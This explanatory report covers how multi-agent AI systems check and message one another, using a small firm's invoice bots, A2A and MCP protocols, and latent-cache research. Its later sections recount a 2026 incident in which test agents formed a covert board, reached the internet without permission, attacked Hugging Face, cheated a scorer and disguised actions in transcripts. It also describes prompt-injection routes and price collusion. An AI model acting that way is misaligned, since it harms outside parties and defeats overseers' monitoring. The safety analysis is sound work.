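| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

More copies may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 can arise in several ways, one of which is a blind spot in the model. Suppose every copy misses the same 5.3% of errors, perhaps because the model has a tax rule wrong, and each copy independently misses 5% of the remaining errors at random. Each copy then misses 10% overall, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third copy reduces the share of errors that all copies miss from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and further copies achieve practically nothing because they have the same blind spot. With three truly independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% would get past all three.

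The owner can estimate the correlation between the bots' misses without knowing anything about the models, by having both bots separately check 200 old invoices with known errors. If each bot misses 20 and they miss 11 of the same ones, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation is 0.5. An estimate from 200 invoices is quite uncertain, but it is far better than assuming the misses are independent.

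Such a test measures ordinary mistakes but reveals little about attacks. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until it fools the model, and wording that fools one copy will probably fool another. For the attacker's invoices, the correlation could be close to 1 even if it was low in the owner's sample. A checking bot that reads the original email is exposed to the same injection as the mail bot. Showing it only the completed form avoids that exposure but may leave it without the evidence it needs to flag a problem.

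### How alike the copies are

Anthropic reported how often copies of a model make the same choice when nothing requires them to, though it did not measure the correlation between the errors they miss. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment with orders to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two of the 30 agents picked at random had both chosen that name is 35% (18/30 × 17/29).

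A shared branch name is at worst a nuisance, but the same tendency did more harm when Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together while each made something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. This is closer to the owner's problem because it suggests that copies make similar mistakes as well as similar choices.

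In a different test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. One agent doing this would have been tolerable, and a system-enforced cap on requests per agent would have helped even with many agents.

Copies can also coordinate when the designer wants them to oppose each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each with the same wholesale price and seeking its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A checking bot told to be adversarial may therefore offer less opposition than its owner expects. However, sellers gain from high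 prices, which gives them a motive to collude that a checker may not have.

Anthropic attributes the similarity to agents differing in only three ways: their model, their context and the software around them. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because their contexts will differ and not all of them will be Claude. The firm's bots have different contexts, but a checking bot that receives the same invoice and much the same instructions as the bill bot is working in conditions close to those of the tests.

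A longer study found a similar narrowing in research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that each led one study over 12 weeks while exchanging criticism and code with their peers. People set the broad themes and the agents chose the rest, clustering around small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. A new method, concept or problem appeared in 20% of their studies and in 89% of the human papers used for comparison. The agents' work scored higher than the human papers on rigour, so agents can work carefully and still cluster.

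### Whether different models restore independence

If copies share blind spots, the obvious remedy is a checking bot from another company. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways to make groups of agents explore more widely, including mixing different models. In their basic setting, three agents talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal, roles or outside information. The researchers turned every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and measured how far the conversation moved from its start. A distance of 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

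The agents kept using new words but introduced few new ideas. In the 1,000-round runs, the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely by 0.140 on the same kind of measure. Combining models from different families did not reliably change this, nor did using different prompts, larger groups or models with fewer safety restrictions.

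The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same model again with more randomness. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but the distance its conversations covered fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model specifically for diversity made separate runs differ more, but only because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

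The finding on mixed models doesn't settle whether the two reviewers should run on different models. Kong and colleagues measured the range of meanings in a conversation, not which errors the models missed. Most conditions had only three runs, so they could have missed a modest benefit from mixing models. The agents also read one another's output for hundreds of rounds, and this feedback may have caused the result, since a single model fed its own output showed much the same pattern. Two reviewers who each read an invoice once and never see each other's opinion don't have this feedback. The study does give the owner a reason not to let the reviewers talk at length before they decide.

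The Minecraft tests offer a small piece of evidence for using different models. Ten agents on GPT-6.1 Sol played against ten on Claude Opus 5.5, and a fault in their tools stopped them from breaking blocks. According to Tom's Hardware, the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. An owner with only Claude agents could have mistaken the repeated wrong conclusion for confirmation. But this is one anecdote from one game, and the Claude agents may have picked up the conclusion from each other.

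A different model can be worth having even if it is worse at the job. When the reviewers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the bill bot misses 10% of errors and the owner can choose between two checkers. One is a copy that also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the bill bot's. The other runs on a weaker model that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. The copy leaves 5.5% of errors undetected. The weaker model leaves 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.032, or 3.2%, and it remains the better choice as long as its correlation with the bill bot is below about 0.29. The correlation may not be that low, since companies train their models on much of the same public text, which is another reason to test both checkers on old invoices.

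### Giving reviewers different evidence

Changing what a reviewer sees may help as much as changing its model. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, in The Decoder, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave one reviewer in its swarm the full transcript of the agent that had written the code, another only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. This is a company's claim about its own product, but the reasoning is sound. A reviewer with the transcript can find where the work went wrong, but it may also accept a bad argument there that could not mislead a reviewer who sees only the output.

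Two reviewers can do better than independent ones if each is good at catching what the other misses, which makes their misses negatively correlated. If each misses 10% of errors, a correlation of about −0.11 would mean that no error gets past both. Two bots that read the same page are unlikely to reach that, but it is more plausible when one reads the page and the other runs a test.

When the research agents reviewed only the text of a manuscript, they often overlooked errors in the code behind the experiments, Times Higher Education reports. In the last week of the study, one laboratory set up its own journal and ran the submitted code and data, which exposed flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed. The firm's equivalent is a short program that compares each invoice with the original order. The program contains no model, so the wording of an email cannot affect its result, and it would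 catch a wrong quantity every time. A checking bot would still be useful because the program would not catch an order that was itself a mistake.

Reviewers with different evidence also need a suitable way to reach a decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts that pointed to the better one were split among individual agents. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the groups, agents either kept the decisive fact to themselves or dropped it once a consensus had formed.

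The firm would have the same difficulty if its bots voted on invoices and only one of them knew that this supplier tends to overcharge. It would do better to collect their objections separately and hold the payment if any bot objects, though this produces more false alarms. If two bots each wrongly object to 5% of sound invoices, independently of each other, the firm will hold 9.75% of them. With three bots, it will hold about 14%. At 20 invoices a month, two bots would wrongly hold about two invoices, which the owner could check personally. At 20,000 a month, the owner would need a better rule or more staff.

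## How agents communicate with one another

The owner's remark that a supplier tends to overcharge helps the firm only if it reaches the agent that decides about the invoice. A multi-persona agent needs no messages because its personas share one context. Separate bots need a channel, meaning any route by which one agent's output reaches another, whether or not a developer intended it. Channels differ in what they leave out and what a person can look up afterwards.

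| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | What doesn't get through | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call and return | Orchestrator, then subagent | The other one | Most of the orchestrator's context; the subagent's working | The assignment and the result; the working only in the subagent's own trace |
| Handoff | The agent that holds the conversation | The next agent | Nothing by default, or whatever a filter removes | One continuous conversation |
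| Direct message | Any agent | The agent it names | Whatever the sender leaves out | A copy in each agent's trace |
| Shared board | Any member | Members who open the post | The same, plus posts that nobody opens | The board |
| Shared files | Any agent that can change them | Any agent that can open them | Usually the reason for a change | The files, and older versions if the software keeps them |
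| Internal states | The sender's model | The receiver's model | Little, if the program copies everything | Numbers that people can't read directly |

### Calls, handoffs and direct messages

In a call and return, an orchestrator sends another agent an assignment and gets back a result, as it would from a tool. Anthropic considers current agents efficient at this because the inputs and outputs are well defined. But the result may be hard to interpret. If the mail bot asks the bill bot whether to dispute an invoice and gets back "no", it can't tell whether the bill bot compared the invoice with the order or just found nothing odd about the total. The owner can find out from the bill bot's trace, if the program saved one.

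A handoff transfers the conversation itself, in one direction. Once the mail bot has handed a supplier's query to the bill bot, the mail bot doesn't see what follows. The next morning, it could tell the same supplier that a payment is still pending when the bill bot has already made it.

Direct messages let any agent write to any other, with neither in charge. Anthropic finds that agents are worse at this than at using one another as tools, because they have to treat the other agent as a lasting colleague with its own goals. The sender also has to guess what the recipient needs without seeing its context. Sending everything is impractical because passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. If the mail bot copied every email to the bill bot, the firm would pay for the same reading twice and expose the bill bot to text written by strangers.

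The number of possible correspondents grows quickly with the size of the group. Each of n agents can write to n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives:

n(n − 1)/2

The firm's three bots form 3 pairs, 10 agents form 45, and 80 agents form 3,160, so going from 10 agents to 80 multiplies the number of pairs by about 70. Large groups can use only a fraction of their pairs. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project could form almost 50 million pairs but reportedly exchanged fewer than 3 million messages. If each message had one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs exchanged no messages. If one of 80 agents acts as an orchestrator and relays messages between the others, the group needs only 79 connections, but every discovery has to pass through that agent.

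### Shared boards and shared files

A shared board needs few connections, because each agent connects only to the board, but the agents still have to read each other's posts. Suppose each of ten agents writes one post of 100 tokens and reads all the others. Together they read 10 × 9 × 100 = 9,000 tokens. With 80 agents the total is 80 × 79 × 100 = 632,000, about 70 times as much. Agents in a large group have to skip some posts, and they may skip one that matters. However, a board lets a person, or an agent that joins late, read the whole discussion in one place.

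Agents can also communicate by changing something that others look at later. When one agent rewrites part of a program, every agent that then opens the file sees the new version, even if nobody announced it. The file seldom shows why it was changed, and the next edit may overwrite the change. Version control software helps because it saves each change with its author's name and a short note. In Anthropic's test, three agents converted the same program into different languages, and some of them used these notes and ordinary text files to propose a truce.

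Owners can easily miss channels of this kind when they work out which bots can influence which. Suppose the bill bot may read the calendar to see when the owner is away. A supplier emails a meeting invitation, the mail bot forwards it, and the calendar bot copies the description into an entry that the bill bot later opens. The supplier's words have reached the bot that can pay, although nobody sent that bot a message. A real example comes from the attack on Hugging Face, during which, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an OpenAI agent turned shared software into an unplanned message board.

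### The Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol

A developer who builds all three bots can choose any message format for them, but bots from different companies need a shared one. Two open standards now provide shared formats, one for connecting agents to tools and the other for connecting agents to each other.

*MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, as a way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. For example, a bank could offer a payment function through an MCP server, a program that lists functions and runs them on request. Any compatible agent with the right login could then call the function.

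MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Earlier versions began with an introductory exchange between client and server, after which the server could track the session. The current version removes both the exchange and the session tracking, according to the changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026). Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that has to keep state between calls issues an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. If the bill bot drafts a payment in one call and confirms it in another, the second call has to include the draft's identifier, which makes the trace easier to follow. The new version also advises against new uses of MCP's own logging feature, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, so developers have to collect a server's logs some other way.

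The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival protocol merged into it that August. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the text of version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), although that number measures endorsement better than use.

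A2A treats every agent as opaque, so an agent that requests work has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. It receives a card describing the other agent and a task whose state changes as the work proceeds. A2A and MCP can work together. For example, a bill bot could receive a request through A2A and then pay through the bank's MCP server.

### A payment request, field by field

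Suppose the firm bought its mail bot and its bill bot from different companies, and the mail bot sends the bill bot a request to pay an invoice. The table shows how the request proceeds, using the main fields from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and invented values.

| Object | Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | name and description | "Bill bot"; "Checks and pays supplier invoices" | Introduces the agent |
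| | supportedInterfaces | A web address, a message format, version 1.0 | Shows where and how to send requests |
| | skills | "pay-invoice", with a description and tags | Lists what the agent offers |
| | securityRequirements | An access key | Shows how the mail bot must log in |
| Message | messageId | m-204 | Identifies this message |
| | role | User | Marks the sender as the side making the request |
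| | parts | Supplier 17, invoice 1047, amount 900, due 30 October | Holds the content |
| | taskId | Empty | Starts a new task |
| Task | id | t-58 | Identifies the job |
| | contextId | c-12 | Groups related tasks and messages |
| | status | Submitted, working, completed | Reports progress |
| | artifacts | A receipt with the bank's reference | Holds the result |

The mail bot first downloads the agent card from a fixed path at the bill bot's web address. The card lists a skill that seems to fit, so the mail bot's program sends the message to the address on the card. The program also states that it uses version 1.0 of the protocol, because the bill bot must otherwise assume the older version 0.3. The bill bot's server creates the task and gives it an identifier. By default, the mail bot then waits until the task ends or needs something from outside. For slow jobs, it can ask for an immediate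 reply and check back later, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the bill bot can send them.

If the message had no due date, the bill bot could change the status to "input required", and the mail bot would supply the date in a second message with the same taskId. Once the payment goes out, the bill bot attaches the receipt and marks the task as completed. A completed task accepts no further messages, so the mail bot would have to start a new task to correct a mistake.

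The bill bot may also need the owner's consent, in which case it can set the status to "authorisation required" and the mail bot can pass the request on to the owner. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that this status doesn't authorise anything and that a password or other credential should reach the bill bot by a separate route. Otherwise, the mail bot could read it. The owner's approval should take a separate route too, because an attacker who had fooled the mail bot could make it report an approval the owner never gave.

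### What A2A does not guarantee

Two bots can misunderstand each other even when every field in the request is valid. A2A lets a message contain any structured data, so it doesn't specify whether 900 means dollars or cents. The skill "pay-invoice" is just a name with a description, tags and perhaps some examples. One company's bot might pay at once and another's might schedule the payment, and the mail bot's model has to infer which from that text. The firm could define each entry in advance, as with the four-entry form, but only outside the protocol.

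A2A doesn't check whether agents' messages are true either. The bill bot itself reports a task as "completed", and the protocol doesn't compare that report with the bank's records. A compromised mail bot could also send a correctly formatted request to pay an invented invoice. Companies can sign their agent cards to show that nobody has altered them since, but Ghumare points out that the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The card's text also enters the other agent's context, so a prompt injection in the card can reach that agent.

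The role field may also cause trouble. A2A labels the mail bot's message as coming from the "user", meaning the side making the request. If the bill bot's developer passes that label on to the model, the model may treat the message as if the owner had written it.

The specification is also fairly permissive about delivery and records. An agent may use the message identifier to detect duplicates but doesn't have to, so if the connection fails and the mail bot resends its request, a carelessly built bill bot could pay twice. An agent also decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and a client that reconnects may miss updates sent in the meantime. The specification therefore warns against relying on messages for critical information and recommends returning results as artifacts. An owner who wants a complete record should have the firm's own software save each message as it passes.

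### Passing internal states instead of text

A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal states. Some researchers have tried having agents exchange those states instead of text. When a model writes text, it picks one token at each step, and the text doesn't show which other tokens were nearly as likely. The model's internal states contain much more detail. This approach is still research, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes deployed systems as coordinating only through natural language.

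Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS for agents that all run on the same model. Each agent except the last works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and the agent's instructions, and the program stores the resulting keys and values in the cache.
2. Instead of choosing a token, the program takes the list of numbers from the model's last layer, converts it with a fixed matrix into the form of an input token, and feeds it back to the model. It does this up to 80 times.
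3. The program copies the cache from every layer and places it in front of the next agent's cache.

In LatentMAS, only the last agent writes text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence on nine benchmarks. LatentMAS did 2.8% better on average than the same team exchanging text, ran about four times as fast and produced 71% fewer output tokens. The 14.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to a single model. Some of the gains over text are very small. For example, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more problem out of 30.

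Zou and colleagues prove that an agent that receives the cache produces the same output as if it had received the earlier agent's output directly. The cache also includes everything the earlier agent read, so by the test of context, agents connected this way are much less separate than the firm's bots. If the mail bot gave its cache to the bill bot, it would pass on the supplier's whole email, including any instruction hidden in it, and the form would no longer protect the firm.

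Better scores don't prove that the second agent used what the first agent sent. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) checked this by swapping caches between questions, and found clear evidence that the channel can carry facts and that the receiver uses them. In one test, only the sender saw a list that paired four invented names with four invented code words. The receiver saw one code word and had to choose the matching name. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, it scored 23–25%, about the same as guessing. With another question's cache, it scored only 11–12%, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other list.

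On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question, which cache it received made little difference. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. Across their Qwen3 tests, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit from having the right cache as large as the 2.8-point gain that LatentMAS claims over text. It seems that a receiver built to use a cache does badly without one but rarely needs what the sender worked out.

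*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports more mixed results from the same kind of swap. On the mathematics set MATH-500, receiving a cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. A cache from a different problem still gave 8.3 of those points, so about 6.7 came from the right content. On easier problems, the right content raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.2 points but appeared to lower the 8-billion-parameter model's by 2.3, though these figures are based on only 100 and 60 problems. Both audits still support testing a system with the wrong cache before attributing its gains to communication.

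Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a conversion step, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a converter and reports accuracy 3.1–5.4% higher than with text. However, when Cheng and colleagues gave the sending model private facts, they detected no transfer of those facts through the released *Cache-to-Cache* converter. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training, but both models read the same prompt before the program blends their caches. Blending may improve an answer, but this form of the method can't pass a bill bot the contents of an email that the bot hasn't seen.

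For the firm, the time saved would not justify losing a record the owner can read, since a four-entry form takes almost no time to write. A cache is also difficult to check for tampering because nobody can proofread it, and *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for this purpose.

### Whether agents use what others know

Agents that share a goal and can talk freely may still fail to pass on what matters, as happened in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, which split the decisive facts among four agents. Groups on most models chose the better option only 17–36% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so the margin of error is less than five points, far smaller than the gap.

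The groups voted after their discussion, so guessing would give a score of 50% only if all four agents voted alike. If each agent guessed independently, the better option would get at least three votes in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31% of the time. If ties count as failures, a score of 36% is slightly better than independent guessing. A score of 17% is much worse, which suggests that these groups were reliably following the misleading facts they had in common.

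Telling agents to trust one another more might help an agent with a decisive fact persuade the others, but it would also make them all easier to deceive. In its tests with a lying scout, Anthropic compared the listener's decisions with two fixed policies. Under the first, the listener believes every report. Under the second, it ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust suits both tests.

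A more selective rule might do well on both. The listener could accept a fact that only one agent reports and reject a claim that two others contradict. But an agent could still deceive the listener by lying only about things no other agent can see, as a compromised mail bot could.

Anthropic also tested whether agents could combine their work. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. As swarms grew, they merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, into the main version. The fraction fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

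Newer models merged most of their changes, but agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did so mainly by working on separate files. Anthropic measured how much agents worked on the same files with a code-sharing score. The score averages the fraction of each file that other agents wrote, weighted by the fraction the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.08. The typical agent's score was low with every model. Only Sonnet 5 combined relatively high code sharing with a high merge rate.

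Assigning roles made little difference. In the basic version, agents formed their own teams. In another, the prompt specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the others. All three versions produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. A high merge rate therefore showed that the pieces fitted together, but not that the game was worth playing. The test is weak evidence against having a chief agent, because none of the models were good at judging what makes a game enjoyable, so better organisation had little chance to improve the result.

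## What users can see of the communication between agents

Suppose the firm has paid an inflated invoice and the owner wants to know what the mail bot told the bill bot. The owner must know which channel the bots use, and a program must have recorded the message where the owner can see it without asking an engineer. The wording has to make sense to a person, and what the bots wrote should accurately explain why they paid.

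### Recorded, shown, understandable and true

Messages between agents may be saved, shown to the owner, understandable or true without being all four. A log on the developer's server saves a message without showing it to the owner. An app may display "Checking invoice 1047" while it works and save nothing. The bots may have written "1047 ok T2", which the owner can see but not interpret. The message "I compared the invoice with the order" is easy to understand, but it is false if the bot never opened the order.

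| Property | One agent with three personas | Three bots |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | One transcript covers all three jobs | Three traces and the messages between them, if each program saves its part |
| Shown to the user | The conversation, perhaps without the tool results | Perhaps only one agent's reply |
| Understandable | One sequence, in order | Several records to match up by time |
| A true account | Everything that could have influenced the payment is there, but the stated reasons may be wrong | The stated reasons may be wrong here too, but the messages limit what each bot could know |

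The multi-persona agent is easier to follow because the supplier's email, the switch to the bookkeeper persona and the payment all appear in one conversation. The program still has to save the full text separately, because it may condense or cut the context when the conversation grows too long.

The agent's stated reasons are less dependable. The model generates them like any other text, and the program doesn't check them against the computation that led to the payment. The bookkeeper persona may write that it paid because the amount matched the order. Even if the amount did match, the persona might not have paid without the words "final reminder" in the supplier's email. To find out, the owner would have to run the same context many times with and without those words.

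Separate bots give the owner some evidence of what influenced a decision that doesn't depend on the bots' own explanations. If the bill bot received only a form with four entries, the words "final reminder" can't have influenced it, whatever explanation it gave afterwards. But this holds only if the owner knows every channel between the bots, including indirect ones such as a calendar entry that both can open. The owner also needs records of what was passed between them, which a bot from another company may not keep or share.

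### What reaches the user

When a lead agent writes the reply, as in Anthropic's research feature, the user gets a summary of the subagents' summaries. In SemaClaw, the orchestrator receives only a subagent's result, so it can't pass the subagent's reasoning on to the user. After a handoff, the user sees more because the specialist replies directly, but may not notice that the agent has changed.

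An accurate summary can still mislead. Suppose the mail bot writes that a supplier tends to overcharge, the bill bot answers that it can't find the order, and the orchestrator tells the owner, "All five invoices paid." This is true but omits the two facts that would have made the owner look more closely.

Showing the user every message doesn't work for a large system. If a swarm sends 175,000 messages and a person spends ten seconds on each, reading them takes about 486 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project wrote nearly 3 million messages in less than four days. Reading those at the same rate would take more than 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work. The firm's three bots might exchange 30 messages a day, which the owner could read in five minutes.

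Reading a random one in a hundred of the 175,000 messages would take just under five hours and give a good idea of what most of them are like. But if only ten of the messages are worrying, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem in games. A player of EVE Online may fight alongside thousands of others, so the game summarizes the battle in three to five items, such as one leader, one target and one bar for the group's health. Game designers know which facts decide a battle, but an agent's owner may learn which message mattered only after a bad payment.

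### What people prefer to see

Research on whether to show users several agents or hide them predates today's language-model agents. *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using four voice assistants: Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, SoundHound's Houndify and Ford's Adasa. In one prototype, Agent Select, users clicked on an assistant and then asked it their question. The other, One For All, sent the question to all four, used embeddings to compare each answer with the question, and read out the answer closest to it in meaning, so users heard only one voice.

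Nineteen people from a computer science department tried both prototypes on tasks from several fields. They significantly preferred One For All for both usability and performance. People rated the answers it selected within 1% of the answers users got by choosing an assistant themselves.

The comparison favoured the hidden agents in some ways. One For All had four answers to choose from, while the users of Agent Select had to choose an agent before they heard any. None of the participants knew Adasa and only one knew Houndify, so their choices were partly guesses. The questionnaire also had one group of questions about the pleasure of having several assistants and another about the pleasure of having one, which makes the ratings harder to compare. The study is reasonable evidence that people dislike having to pick an agent, but because the four assistants never communicated with one another,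 it doesn't show whether people would want to read what agents write to each other.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that people need to see several voices even if they find a single voice more convenient. They note that users give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them too readily, so a preference for an interface doesn't prove that it serves its users well. Their paper reviews other people's work without adding an experiment. Some of the evidence they cite for interfaces that make people think harder comes from chatbots with a single voice. In a study of 94 university students, for example, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks probing questions. Students who used it got higher scores for their research projects and for reflective thinking. ChatGraPhT (2025) comes closer to showing how agents work. It has a branching map of the conversation and two assistants that offer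 guidance, but its developers evaluated it through their own use.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) that did show people several agents at once. The agents took positions on contested subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games, and they changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated participants. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that several agents can broaden what people consider, but warn that an unbalanced group could increase the pressure to conform.

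That warning seems the more important point for the firm's owner. If the app shows the mail bot, the bill bot and a checking bot all approving an invoice, the owner may feel surer than one approval would justify, even though the three may run on the same model and make the same mistake. The app would help more by showing what each bot had checked, for example that only one of them had opened the order. None of these experiments tested such a display or showed people the messages that agents sent each other while working together.

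### The message board at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

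On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in software that the agents shared, and others found it. The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

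METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most already had the data they needed, but they had obtained it by cheating, and they wrote that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject the data. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' messages had started two months earlier. This timeline comes from OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

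| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another, and a message board forms |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a test whose agents use an improvised board, and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the shared software fail; responders take it offline, and the later rebuild clears the board |
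| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

OpenAI's systems held the messages from the start, and some of its staff saw them but didn't grasp their importance. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided in June that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response in early July did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 69 days after the first note, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

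Messages between agents can be public and still go unnoticed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 472* (2026) about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In mid-June, the agents used the wiki to pool answers to their task, although they had permission only to read the internet, not to write to it. The posting almost stopped a day after OpenAI found out, but the public learned of it only after outside researchers found the posts.

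### Reading the messages afterwards

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The agents posted too fast for anyone to follow the board by reading it. From the first message to the end of 13 July, they averaged about one message every six seconds. Someone reading day and night at ten seconds per message would have finished that period about 25,000 messages behind.

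The wording also made the messages hard to understand. Many posts were long strings of capital letters, agents' names and code words, joined by underscores. "Poisoned", for example, described an agent that had already seen the cheated answer and therefore expected the scorer to reject it. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it usually meant a particular agent. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, quotes a software engineer who found the messages cult-like. Some do urge other agents to accept "permadeath", which in context seems to mean taking part in an experiment that would probably make an agent fail its own task. A reader without that context could mistake a technical request for fanaticism, or overlook a dangerous request because it looks like jargon.

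METR analysed the material using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents wrote over a thousand pages, which the investigators struggled to check. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the agent that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. Using AI readers made the investigation possible in the time available, but the investigators had to rely on another layer of summaries.

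The record was also false in places. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind, though it could have missed more careful ones. But the agents' reasoning was surprisingly frank. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and many wrote that they wanted to deceive the scorer, apparently without trying to hide it. The stated reasoning here was sometimes a better guide than the list of actions.

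That is some support for monitoring what agents write as they reason. OpenAI already had programs for this but was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. Agents might also reveal less if developers rewarded harmless-looking reasoning during training.

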